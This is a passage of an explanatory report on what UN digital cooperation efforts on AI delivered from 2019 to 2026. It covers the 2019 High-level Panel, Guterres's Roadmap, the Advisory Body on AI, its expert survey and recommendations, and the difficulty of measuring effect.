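# What UN digital cooperation initiatives have delivered on AI, 2019 to 2026

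## How the UN acts on AI, and how to judge delivery

The United Nations uses "digital cooperation" to mean joint work by governments, companies, researchers and civil society on access to digital technology, the rules that should govern it, and how countries can limit its harms. In June 2019, a panel convened by Secretary-General António Guterres published the first major UN report on digital cooperation, which covered artificial intelligence (AI) as one subject among many. Seven years later, AI dominates the field, and the UN has a scientific panel on AI, an annual meeting about governing it, and a proposal for a worldwide framework to manage its risks.

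How much such steps can change depends on the UN's powers. It has 193 member states and acts through organs with very unequal powers.

### Who can do what

The United Nations Charter, the organisation's founding treaty of 1945, makes the Secretary-General its chief administrative officer. He runs the staff, convenes experts, commissions reports and may bring to the Security Council any matter that he thinks threatens international peace, but he cannot make rules for states. On 23 November 2026 Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risk within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so someone else will have to pursue the request.

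The General Assembly, where each state has one vote, can discuss almost anything and make recommendations to members. It can also create new UN bodies, but these have only the powers it gives them. The scientific panel on AI, for example, sets no rules and enforces no standards, according to UN News' *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study*. The Assembly has real power over states only on money. It approves the UN budget and divides the cost among the members, and a state that falls two years behind on its payments loses its vote unless the Assembly excuses it.

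The Security Council has fifteen members, and its decisions bind states. If it finds a threat to the peace, it can order sanctions or authorise force under Chapter VII of the Charter. Decisions on anything beyond procedure need nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto them. The Council has debated AI several times since 2023.

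Specialised agencies such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, are more independent. Each has its own founding treaty and governing body, so neither the Secretary-General nor the Assembly can give it orders. ITU develops technical standards that manufacturers and governments may adopt. UNESCO issues recommendations for states to change their laws and policies. Both also run projects in individual countries. Much of this work is capacity building, which means helping countries get the skills, data, computing power and institutions they lack.

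### What "non-binding", "consensus" and "voluntary" mean in practice

Most of what the UN has produced on AI is not legally binding. According to the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, a guide for organisers of student simulations, General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, and only Security Council resolutions have the potential to be binding. A treaty would bind the states that ratify it, but Guterres's proposed framework is "not a treaty" and "not regulation", according to his technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, quoted in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Gill described it as something countries could use to build up their own AI safety institutions.

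A non-binding resolution can still have immediate consequences inside the UN, and its verbs indicate where. In its resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the UN General Assembly "establishes" a scientific panel and an annual meeting on AI governance, "decides" when the meeting takes place and "requests" staff support from the Secretary-General. These steps follow more or less automatically because the UN's own staff answer to the Assembly. The resolution uses the weaker verb "encourages" for states and companies.

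The same United Nations guide estimates that the General Assembly adopts roughly 80% of its resolutions by consensus, meaning that no state asked for a vote. A state can let a text through and then put its reservations on record, so consensus does not mean that every state supports the text. The Assembly adopted the 2025 AI resolution this way. At the same meeting, the United States did not ask for a vote on the AI text but cast the only vote against a text on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The guide favors consensus because states more readily carry out a text they all accepted. That is plausible, but negotiators soften whatever a powerful state might refuse, so the resulting text may require little of any state.

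Voluntary funding is money that governments, foundations or companies choose to give beyond compulsory dues, and can stop giving. The 2025 resolution created a panel of 40 experts and a yearly conference, and told the Secretary-General to support them "within existing resources". The Assembly appealed to donors, including the private sector, for any further funding and asked that their contributions be public. Existing staff therefore take on extra work, and the scale of that work depends on how much donors give. Some possible donors also have a commercial stake in AI.

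### Frontier AI and the companies that build it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models and agents at a given time, so a frontier model of 2024 is an ordinary one in 2026. A general-purpose model, like the ones behind ChatGPT, can do a wide range of tasks, while a narrow system might only read mammograms. An agent is an AI system that plans and acts towards a goal, often with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Frontier AI risk is the chance of large-scale harm from these systems through misuse, accident or loss of control. Loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system.

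A handful of companies build frontier AI, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. The Preliminary Report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) gives the best overview of this concentration. Of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters (large groups of specialised chips that train and run models), 75% was in the United States in 2025, 15% in China and 10% in the rest of the world. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models that year, compared with 35 in China and 13 everywhere else. Private firms produced 91% of these models.

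Neither set of numbers measures frontier AI exactly. The cluster shares count machines by location, so an American company's data centre in the Gulf would fall in the remaining 10%. "Notable" is also a looser standard than "frontier", so the 13 models from other countries probably overstate how many of those countries are near the frontier. Both points suggest that control is, if anything, more concentrated than the figures imply. The supply chain has a few choke points elsewhere, including ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan, which has no seat at the UN. Each firm holds 80% or more of the world market for a step in making advanced chips.

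The UN has no direct authority over these companies. Its members are states, and the Charter places its obligations on states. Article 2(7) also keeps the UN out of matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, except when the Security Council takes enforcement measures. A UN rule therefore affects a company only if a government turns it into national law or the company decides to follow it. Even the Council's sanctions work through governments, which must apply them to firms on their territory.

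Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that accountability must reach the companies that build AI, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Only governments can bring that about, and the two whose decisions matter most, the United States and China, could each veto any binding Council decision aimed at their own firms.

### Output, uptake and effect

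A UN action can "deliver" in three senses. Output means that the action produced something new, such as a report, resolution, panel or meeting. The document itself is enough to prove output. Uptake means that states or companies used what was produced, for example by writing it into law, adopting a standard or paying for a programme. Proving uptake requires records of that use. Effect means that their conduct, or the risk itself, changed as a result. Proving effect requires a comparison with what would have happened if the UN had done nothing.

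An older case from public health shows how much the three can differ. In 1981 the World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization (WHO), adopted the International Code of Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes. The Code, the undisputed output in this case, is a set of recommendations against promoting infant formula, bottles and teats in ways that undermine breastfeeding.

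By 2022, after four decades, about 70% of countries had put at least part of the non-binding Code into law. *The effect of the implementation of the international code of marketing* (Lima Constantino, Pichler and colleagues, 2024) reports WHO's 2022 scores for the laws of 194 countries. Twenty-five countries had laws substantially in line with the Code, 42 were moderately in line, 69 had some provisions, and 58, including the United States, had no legal measures.

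Far fewer countries enforce it. *Monitoring and enforcement of Code-based legal measures to protect breastfeeding* (Ching, Sethi and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2016 survey in which 32 of the 194 countries reported a formal mechanism for monitoring and enforcement, and six had a dedicated budget for it. By 2022, 83 countries had laws that named a responsible agency and 91 had laws that defined sanctions, but a law that defines a penalty does not show that the penalty has been imposed. Seven of the eight countries in South Asia have Code-based legal measures, but Ching and colleagues found too little monitoring there, and monitors' findings often did not reach the agencies that could act on them.

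WHO's latest status report on the Code, *Marketing of breast-milk substitutes* (2026), reports an association between stronger laws and higher rates of breastfeeding. That association could exist even if the Code changed nothing for children, since governments that already care about breastfeeding are the most likely to legislate for it.

Lima Constantino and colleagues estimated how writing the Code into law affected child deaths in Tanzania, which did so in 1994, and Ghana, which did so in 2000. They compared each country with a weighted mix drawn from twenty African and Latin American countries without such laws, choosing the weights so that the mix closely matched the country's child deaths in the years before the law. The gap that opened afterwards was their estimate of the law's effect. They then repeated the procedure on each of the twenty countries to see how often a gap that large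 appeared by chance.

Deaths from lower respiratory infections, mainly pneumonia, fell furthest below the twin in Ghana and Tanzania, the two countries with the law. Each ranked first of 21, which gives a p-value of 1/21, or 0.048, the smallest the design can produce. Only Ghana's result remained significant on a stricter test. For diarrhoea, Tanzania showed an effect on the looser test and Ghana showed none. Neither country showed a significant effect on overall child mortality.

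This study is careful and has good data, but its result is still a "maybe". It measures the effect of two national laws. To credit the 1981 Code, one would also have to show that Ghana and Tanzania would not have passed those laws without it, which seems likely given how closely the laws follow the Code.

### Why effect is harder to show for AI

Almost none of the conditions that made the Ghana and Tanzania study possible exist for AI. A General Assembly resolution goes to all 193 member states at once, so there is no unaffected group to compare against. Only a few companies matter most, and most of them answer to one of two governments. European laws, US state laws, government institutes that test AI models, summits outside the UN and the companies' own safety policies also push in the same direction at the same time. If a company starts to publish its risk assessments in 2026, the UN is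 one of several possible causes and seldom the most likely.

The UN's AI panel has also had little time to show results. Tanzania legislated 13 years after the Code and Ghana 19 years after, while the General Assembly set up the panel in August 2025 and appointed its members only in February 2026. There is no good data series for tracking outcomes, either. Statisticians estimate child deaths every year, but nobody has a yearly count of the disasters that frontier AI nearly caused.

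A claim that a UN text influenced a government or company is stronger when that government or company cites the text or copies a detail found nowhere else, or when the people who made the decision name the UN as a reason. It is weaker when the government or company was already doing what the UN asked. Often nobody has checked for an effect. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found dozens of AI governance instruments in use across the world and reported that they rarely measure real-world effectiveness. A lack of proof is therefore weak evidence of failure for a panel whose members took up their posts this year, and stronger evidence against a text that has been in circulation since 2019.

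### The steps from 2019 to 2026

- **June 2019:** The Secretary-General's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation publishes its report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*.
- **June 2020:** The Secretary-General publishes his Roadmap for Digital Cooperation.
- **November 2021:** UNESCO's member states adopt the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence.
- **October 2023:** The Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body) begins work.
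- **21 March 2024:** The General Assembly adopts resolution 78/265, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
- **1 July 2024:** The Assembly adopts resolution 78/311, on capacity building in AI.
- **September 2024:** The Advisory Body publishes its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*.
- **22 September 2024:** The Assembly adopts the Global Digital Compact (the Compact), a non-binding agreement on digital technology, as an annex to the Pact for the Future.
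- **26 August 2025:** The Assembly adopts resolution 79/325, which sets up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue).
- **February 2026:** The Assembly appoints the Scientific Panel's 40 members.
- **1 July 2026:** The Scientific Panel releases its Preliminary Report. The United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive one in 2027.
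- **6–7 July 2026:** The first Global Dialogue meets in Geneva.
- **23 November 2026:** At a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, the Secretary-General calls for a multilateral framework on AI risk within a year.

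## 2018–2022: The first digital cooperation panel and its roadmap

In July 2018 Guterres set up the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation to find gaps in policy and research and propose ways to strengthen international cooperation, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *UN Launches High-Level Panel On Digital Cooperation* (2018). The panel's chairs were Melinda Gates, co-chair of the Gates Foundation, and Jack Ma, then executive chairman of the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. Its 20 members, who served as individuals rather than delegates, included Vint Cerf, a Google executive who had co-designed the internet's basic protocols, and the economist Jean Tirole.

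Jovan Kurbalija and Amandeep Singh Gill directed the panel's staff. Kurbalija had founded DiploFoundation, which trains diplomats in internet policy. Gill, an Indian diplomat, had been chairing UN talks on autonomous weapons, and he returned four years later as the UN's technology envoy.

The panel published *The Age of Digital Interdependence* in June 2019. Several of its eleven recommendations dealt with getting people online and helping them use digital services, and only one, 3C, was about AI.

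### The recommendation on AI

Guterres reprinted the panel's recommendation 3C in his reply, the United Nations' *Road map for digital cooperation* (2020). The panel wanted developers to design autonomous systems whose decisions could be explained, and it wanted humans to stay accountable for using them. Audits and certification schemes would check the systems against engineering and ethical standards. The panel also said that "life-and-death decisions should not be delegated to machines."

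Explaining a decision means giving the reasons that actually produced it. In 2019 this was hard but often possible. If a bank's model refused a loan, an analyst could usually work out how much income, debts and missed payments had each affected the score. Nobody can yet do this reliably for a large language model, which computes its answers using billions of learned parameters and may give a wrong account of its own reasons. A regulator who applied the panel's sentence strictly would have to keep today's frontier models out of hiring, lending and policing.

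The call for audits has held up better, since an auditor can test almost any kind of system once a standard exists for it. But the panel did not settle who should write the standards, who should carry out the audits, or what should happen to a company whose system failed one, and instead asked for more cooperation to work out these questions.

The sentence about life and death applied most obviously to weapons that select and attack targets without a person's approval. The panel was adding its support to a campaign against these weapons that was well under way. Guterres had already called for a ban, and states were discussing the weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate arms.

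### Three designs for cooperation

The panel also thought that digital cooperation itself needed better machinery. The UN's main venue was the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly meeting open to governments, companies, engineers and campaigners, which has no power to decide anything. The panel offered three designs:

- **IGF Plus** would keep the forum and add working parts to it. One unit would bring organisations together on urgent problems, another would draft policies for governments and others to adopt, and a help desk would answer requests for assistance.
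- **Distributed co-governance** would copy the way engineers agree on internet standards. Volunteers from companies, governments and universities would form a network around a problem and write norms for it. Governments and regulators would then decide whether to adopt them.
- **Digital commons** would treat parts of the digital world as a shared resource, like the high seas. Different organisations would each lead work on one subject, and a small UN secretariat would pull together what they learned.

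None of the three could compel a government or a company. IGF Plus required the least change, and by May 2020 Guterres saw momentum behind it. He endorsed a list of improvements to the forum, including a new high-level body to handle urgent issues. In 2021 the Just Net Coalition, a network of civil society groups, organised an open letter against that body, arguing that it would give large technology companies a privileged place in setting global rules. Guterres went ahead, and in 2022 he appointed an IGF Leadership Panel with Cerf as its first chair. DiploFoundation's policy-tracking site, Digital Watch, traces the panel to the Roadmap.

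The Leadership Panel gives advice, promotes the forum and helps it raise money. The IGF Plus design went much further and would have had the forum produce policy.

### The Roadmap of June 2020

After the 2019 report came out, UN staff wrote to member states and more than 300 organisations, and over 100 sent comments. Discussion groups then worked through the recommendations, each under a few "champions". One champion for AI was the Future of Life Institute, according to its *United Nations* page. The institute is a non-profit that works on extreme risks from advanced technology and had a long-standing interest in frontier AI risk.

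Guterres launched his Roadmap for Digital Cooperation on 11 June 2020. He set out actions on internet access, digital public goods (such as free software and open data), inclusion, capacity building, human rights, AI, digital trust and security, and the arrangements for digital cooperation. The sections on AI take up seven of the 96 paragraphs.

Those paragraphs identify three shortcomings. Developing countries were largely missing from the main AI forums, more than 160 sets of AI principles existed with no common platform to connect them, and public authorities lacked the expertise to oversee the technology. Guterres's remedy was an advisory body with seats for member states, UN agencies, companies, universities and civil society. It would advise him and the wider world on trustworthy AI and provide a forum for sharing good practice.

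Guterres's proposal on AI was weaker than the panel's. The panel had asked for audits and certification of AI systems, whereas Guterres suggested that the new body might be a forum to "exchange views on artificial intelligence standardization and compliance efforts". eTrade for all's *Digital Roadmap* analysis ranks his personal commitments by strength, placing the digital inclusion coalition ("I will establish") first and the AI body ("I intend to establish") fourth. The technology envoy, ranked second, had a target year of 2021, while the AI body had no target year.

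The roadmap's AI paragraphs also do not discuss systems that can do many different tasks. The uses they mention are navigation, content recommendation and genome sequencing. The dangers they mention are autonomous weapons, deepfakes, and facial recognition that erodes rights or worsens discrimination. All of these were real in 2020, and several have grown since.

The Roadmap came at an unlucky time. It is dated 29 May 2020, one day after researchers at OpenAI posted their paper on GPT-3, a language model that could translate, answer questions and write simple code when given a few examples in its prompt, without separate training for each task. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to selected outside developers on 11 June, the day Guterres launched the Roadmap.

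It would be unfair to blame the 2019 panel for missing this. GPT-2, the best-known language model at the time, wrote fluent paragraphs that soon became incoherent, and few governments paid attention to it. The omission is harder to excuse in later years, because the UN was still consulting on the same 2020 proposal while the models improved.

### Why the AI body took over three years

The proposal for a UN advisory body moved slowly from the start. In October 2020, participants at a meeting in Riyadh held preliminary talks on whether the body was feasible, according to Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia hosts key meeting to discuss establishment of UN advisory body* (2020). In April 2021, the United Nations' progress report, *Implementing the Secretary-General's Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* (2021), described consultations as continuing, partly through a website. A UN speaker still called the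 body a proposal in the United Nations' *Remarks at International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2021* (2021).

The Envoy on Technology was responsible for carrying out the Roadmap. In 2019 Guterres had promised to appoint one, and in January 2021 he chose Fabrizio Hochschild Drummond, a Chilean UN official who had run the organisation's 75th-anniversary programme and coordinated the follow-up to the panel. Within a week Guterres put him on leave while investigators looked into complaints of harassment and abuse of authority, as Reuters' *UN chief puts technology envoy on leave over harassment inquiry* (2021) reported. Hochschild denied wrongdoing and later challenged the investigators' findings, which the UN had not made public by the end of that year.

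PassBlue's *UN Signals That the Search for a New Tech Envoy May Be Underway* (2021) reports that Guterres apparently could not name a successor until the case ended. Maria-Francesca Spatolisano, an assistant secretary-general with another job in the UN's economic department, filled in with three staff from the old anniversary office. The office's funding came from outside the regular UN budget, mainly from European governments and foundations, and ran only to December 2021.

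Some member states had also complained that Hochschild had little background in technology and that Guterres had picked him without an open process. In October 2020, the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a network of civil society groups, had asked for a transparent selection and an envoy with real expertise. In its *Stakeholder position on tech envoy appointment*, APC welcomed the open call for candidates in the second search and noted that the job description included some of its earlier points, but it still pressed for transparency in the final choice.

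Guterres appointed Gill on 10 June 2022, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Appoints Amandeep Singh Gill of India Envoy on Technology* (2022). Unlike Hochschild, Gill had co-directed the panel's staff and then led a research project on digital health and AI in Geneva.

The vacancy accounts for only part of the delay. It lasted about sixteen months, and roughly sixteen more passed between Gill's appointment and the creation of the AI body. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, during that second period.

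Outside events probably did more than anything inside the UN to end the wait for an advisory body. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. By the summer of 2023, the G7 group of rich democracies had started its own process on AI, Britain had announced a summit on AI safety, and the UN risked being left behind. In July 2023, Guterres told the Security Council that he was convening an advisory board. Nominations closed on 31 August, according to the United Nations' *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* page, which traces the idea to the Roadmap. The body's final report, the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), dates its formation to October 2023.

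Once Guterres wanted the body badly enough, creating it took about three months, which suggests that the delay before 2023 was due more to a lack of urgency than to the difficulty of assembling a committee.

The body that the UN Secretary-General created in 2023 also differed from the one he had promised in 2020. The 2020 plan gave seats to governments and organisations, while the 2023 members served in a personal capacity. The body's task had also grown, from giving advice and sharing good practice to recommending how the world should govern AI.

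### From the Roadmap to a compact

The panel had wanted states to adopt a global commitment on digital cooperation for the UN's 75th anniversary in 2020. That September, they adopted a general declaration with one short paragraph on the subject and asked Guterres to report back within a year with ideas for the organisation's future.

He answered in September 2021 with *Our Common Agenda*, a report on nearly everything the UN does. In it he proposed that governments, the UN, companies and civil society agree on a Global Digital Compact at a "Summit of the Future". His suggested topics included connecting every person and school to the internet, keeping the internet from splitting into separate national networks, giving people control over their data, protecting human rights online, and regulating AI in line with shared values.

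Volunteers and UN agencies had been carrying out the Roadmap item by item, so each item depended on whoever cared about it. A compact would require all member states to negotiate and agree on a single text covering these subjects. The text would have more authority than the Roadmap and a set date, but any determined government would have the chance to weaken a line it disliked. AI was still one topic among several, and most of the proposed topics would have made sense in 2019.

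Guterres had hoped to hold the summit in 2023, but it took place in September 2024. The Assembly adopted the Compact there, so the panel's anniversary commitment came four years late and in a different form.

### What the recommendations turned into

The April 2021 progress report is the most useful check on the early promises, although the office that published it was responsible for the work and so had reason to describe that work favorably. The table compares the report with what happened later.

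| The panel's request, 2019 | Guterres's promise, 2020 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Affordable internet access for every adult by 2030 | Targets, new sources of finance and support for Giga, a UN project to connect schools | Pilots had connected almost 3,000 schools by April 2021 |
| A platform for sharing digital public goods | Support for the new Digital Public Goods Alliance | The Alliance had over 500 submissions for its database by April 2021 |
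| Policies and measures for digital inclusion | A coalition and annual scorecards | Both were still at the design stage in April 2021 |
| Help desks for governments and others | A training network and a joint facility of two UN agencies | The agencies were still designing the network in April 2021 |
| A review of how human rights law applies to technology | UN guidance on checking technology for harm to rights | An online collection of existing guidance opened; new guidance was in preparation |
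| Explainable, accountable and audited AI | An advisory body | Guterres formed it in October 2023 |
| A global commitment on digital trust and security | Talks on a possible statement by all states | No separate statement emerged |
| New machinery for digital cooperation | Changes to the IGF and a technology envoy | An envoy in 2021, a replacement in 2022 and the IGF Leadership Panel in 2022 |

eTrade for all's ranking of the verbs used in the promises predicted little about what followed. Ten months later, the firmest promise, the inclusion coalition, had become a plan for a "network of networks".

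Digital public goods are the clearest case of uptake. Norway and Sierra Leone founded the Digital Public Goods Alliance with UNICEF, the UN children's agency, and the Indian technology group iSPIRT. The Roadmap presents the Alliance as a direct response to a gap the panel had identified, and its definition of digital public goods includes open AI models. The 500 submissions are candidates for a catalogue, and their number doesn't show how many governments used any of them.

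Giga has connected schools, but this is weak evidence that the Roadmap had an effect, because the Roadmap describes the project as already running. Two years of follow-up may have brought Giga attention and partners, but the record does not show whether that work led to any additional schools being connected.

On AI, the period produced reports and recommendations but very little else. If governments later demanded explainable and accountable systems, that would not show that they had listened to the panel, which reported in June 2019. The European Commission's expert group had already asked for both in its ethics guidelines that April, and 42 countries had endorsed similar principles at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in May. The panel's AI recommendation contains little that lawmakers could not have found elsewhere.

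Money was the most obvious gap. The envoy's office depended on donations. In November 2023, a month after Guterres formed the AI body, Gill's staff applied to a voluntary fund for $357,581 to support the body's work, including about $255,000 for travel. The first risk listed in their application, the United Nations' *Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is that AI would outpace efforts at a global approach, which they rated "very likely".

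On the application form, they also had to say what they had learned from earlier work. They replied in one sentence that they had applied lessons from supporting the 2018 panel, but didn't name any. The plan suggests they had learned at least one, which was to set deadlines. Guterres had promised an AI body in 2020 without giving a date, whereas this one had a year to work and had to deliver its first report within two months.

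## 2023–2024: The Advisory Body on AI

Eight months after ChatGPT came out, the United Kingdom called the Security Council's first debate on AI. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) said that generative AI, which produces text and images, had left him "shocked and impressed".

The advisory board that Guterres promised at the Security Council debate was to report on options for governing AI by the end of the year. According to IISD's *Security Council Debates AI's Impacts on Peace, Sustainable Development*, he also welcomed calls from some states for a new UN entity and named three models for it: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sends inspectors into nuclear plants; the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets safety standards for international flights; and the Intergovernmental Panel on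 Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses published research and has no authority over anyone. Guterres didn't choose among them, but in the UN text of the speech he wanted the entity to run agreed monitoring mechanisms, which sounds more like the IAEA.

Guterres launched the High-level Advisory Body on AI on 26 October 2023. In the United Nations' *Press Remarks Launching High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he recalled an app that had shown him giving a speech in flawless Chinese, a language he does not speak. He worried about misinformation, bias, surveillance, fraud and the concentration of expertise in a few companies and countries, but declined to go into "doomsday scenarios".

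A week later, Guterres attended the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in England, according to *The UN takes on AI* (Nover, 2023). At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union endorsed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Britain had invited a limited group to discuss the most dangerous systems, while Guterres wanted every country to have a say on AI in general. The Advisory Body followed his approach, giving more attention to who takes part in governing AI than to what the strongest models might do.

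### Thirty-nine members

Guterres chose the 39 members, from 33 countries, out of more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. Gill, his technology envoy, was one of the 39 and served as member secretary. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, as ETCentric's *Google, Microsoft, Sony Tapped for UN AI Governance Board* (2023) reported. Business Standard's *United Nations creates 39-member advisory body to address AI governance* names three more executives: Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI, Natasha Crampton, who ran responsible AI at Microsoft, and Hiroaki Kitano, Sony's chief technology officer.

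The other members included the AI minister of the United Arab Emirates, a Franciscan friar who works on the ethics of technology, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and the Future of Life Institute. The final report is a "majority consensus" that no member had to endorse in full, so outsiders cannot tell who objected to what.

The donors were eleven governments, the European Union, the association of French-speaking countries and the Omidyar Network Fund. They did not include the United States, China or any AI company.

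### The interim report and its critics

The Advisory Body published its interim report on 21 December 2023. It described a "global governance deficit" in which a few companies in a few states controlled AI, while its harms fell on people elsewhere. It proposed five principles: AI governance should include everyone, serve the public interest, be developed alongside rules on data, be universal and networked, and rest on the UN Charter and human rights law.

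The Advisory Body's members also listed seven functions that an international institution might perform. The United Nations' *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023) presented this list as the centrepiece. The members ranked the functions by "hardness". The softest was to regularly assess where AI was heading. The two hardest were to monitor risks and coordinate emergency responses, and to hold states and companies to binding norms. The members did not yet choose among the functions.

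Kaye (2024), a law professor and former UN human rights expert, gave the fullest early critique in *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report*. He found the principles too abstract to settle a real dispute, such as one between people's privacy and an AI developer's wish to use their data. He also noted that the body's members complained of concentrated power but proposed making national rules compatible with one another, which large companies also want. They never raised competition law or mentioned the UN's own human rights office. ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, objected in its *UN response to Governing AI for Humanity report* that journalists were missing from the categories of people at risk.

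Some of this influenced the final text. The members gave the UN human rights office a role in several proposals and cited the UN's principles on business and human rights. They gave less attention to competition law, which they left to national and regional authorities and suggested as a subject for workshops. The final list of vulnerable groups still omits journalists.

Between the two reports, the members received more than 250 written submissions from over 150 organisations and 100 individuals, and held more than 40 briefings and meetings. Gill's office visited China and Silicon Valley in April 2024. The members also ran 18 "deep dives", expert discussions of single subjects, with over 500 participants. Three were on peace and security, two on agriculture and one on faith. Judging by their titles, none was about loss of control, and the closest were probably those on technical standards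 and on open-source models.

### What 348 experts worried about

From 13 to 25 May 2024, Gill's office surveyed 348 experts from 68 countries. About seven in ten were "concerned" or "very concerned" that AI harms would become substantially more serious or widespread within 18 months. Almost three-quarters expected technical progress to speed up, and 89% expected adoption to speed up.

The experts then rated 14 kinds of harm. These are the shares who were concerned or very concerned about the six that the final report highlights:

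| Harm | Share |
|---|---|
| Damage to the integrity of information, such as disinformation | 78% |
| Use of AI by states in armed conflict | 75% |
| Inequality from concentrated control of AI | 74% |
| Malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups | 72% |
| Discrimination, particularly against marginalised communities | 67% |
| State uses that harm individuals, such as mass surveillance | 65% |

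At least half of the experts were worried about 12 of the 14 risks. The exceptions were unintended autonomous actions by AI systems, which included loss of control, and unintended interactions among several systems. Experts from outside the Western group of countries were more worried about autonomous actions than experts from within it, averaging 3.28 compared with 2.95 on a five-point scale.

The question covered only 18 months, so this result does not show that experts thought loss of control unimportant. Someone who expected a catastrophe in 2030 could truthfully have answered "not concerned". The sample was also not random, because Gill's office invited people from its own and the members' networks, then added others by referral. Half of those who replied came from the Western group, and 127 had experience of training or developing AI. The survey is decent evidence of what concerned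 people around the UN process in the spring of 2024.

The 18 months ran out in November 2025. The General Assembly appointed the UN's scientific panel on AI three months later.

### The 118 countries

The final report came out on 19 September 2024, according to the United Nations' *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024). Its best-known finding is a count. The members took seven international initiatives on AI from outside the UN:

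- the OECD's AI Principles (2019)
- the AI principles of the G20 group of large economies (2019)
- a ministerial declaration by the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- a statement by G7 technology ministers (2023)
- the ministerial statement from the follow-up summit in Seoul (2024)

*Governing AI for Humanity*, the Advisory Body's final report, published in September 2024, examined participation in seven AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Of the UN's 193 member states, seven were party to all of the initiatives and 118 to none.

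| UN regional group | States | Party to none |
|---|---|---|
| Western European and Others | 29 | 0 |
| Eastern European | 23 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| African | 54 | 48 |

The count of seven countries in all seven initiatives is almost uninformative. Those countries are the G7 members (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the sample includes a G7 statement, so no other country could have been in all seven. The count of 118 countries in none of the initiatives is more robust. Dropping the G7 statement would not change it, because the G7 countries are also in the other six.

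The figure of 118 countries depends on what the members left out. They excluded regional schemes, such as those of the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and UN texts, namely UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the two General Assembly resolutions of 2024. They also did not count a country as taking part in an initiative just because the European Union or African Union had joined it. So a country among the 118 could have had its own AI strategy, belonged to a regional scheme and approved all three UN texts.

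Signatures also do not measure a country's influence. China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but not the Seoul statement, and it scores well below Italy, which has far less influence over frontier AI.

The count does show that most states, including nearly all of Africa, had no part in the main international talks on AI outside the UN. The members argued that this makes AI more dangerous, because a ban on some kind of AI would hold only if all countries accepted it and someone monitored compliance. Their argument is convincing for the use of AI, since people can run a public model almost anywhere. It is less convincing for the training of frontier models, because an agreement among the few states that host the developers and make the chips would cover nearly all of it.

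### The seven recommendations

The Advisory Body's members wanted to fix three problems: too few countries took part in AI governance, existing efforts were poorly coordinated, and promises were not kept. They estimated the cost of only one of their seven proposals, the fund.

The Advisory Body recommended an international scientific panel on AI to help governments that knew much less about the technology than the companies building it. Between 30 and 50 unpaid, independent experts would publish a yearly survey of capabilities and risks, a quarterly digest on uses of AI for development, and extra reports when new dangers appeared. They would meet mostly online with support from UN staff, so the panel would cost little. It would have no power beyond publishing, and the Advisory Body did not propose giving it a right to see companies' unreleased models or data. Minkara (2026), writing for the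 UN's information centre in Washington, calls the panel that the General Assembly later set up "the direct product" of this recommendation.

The advisory body proposed **a policy dialogue on AI governance** to include the 118 countries that were party to none of the international AI governance initiatives it had reviewed. Governments, companies and civil society would meet twice a year, alongside existing UN meetings to save money. One meeting would focus more on opportunities and the other more on risks. States could voluntarily share AI incidents that had overwhelmed their own agencies. The dialogue would have no decision-making power, but the members hoped that regular contact would build trust between rivals and perhaps eventually lead to new norms. States agreed to hold it once a year.

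The Advisory Body proposed an **AI standards exchange** in response to the growing number of AI standards. The three main international sources of technical standards (ITU, the engineers' association IEEE, and ISO and IEC, which work together) had 3 AI standards between them in 2018 and 117 by mid-2024, but still had no agreed definitions of words like "fairness", "safety" and "transparency". The exchange would keep a register of definitions and standards, debate their quality and identify gaps. It would not write or impose standards, though the members noted that an agency could one day check compliance against formal safety standards.

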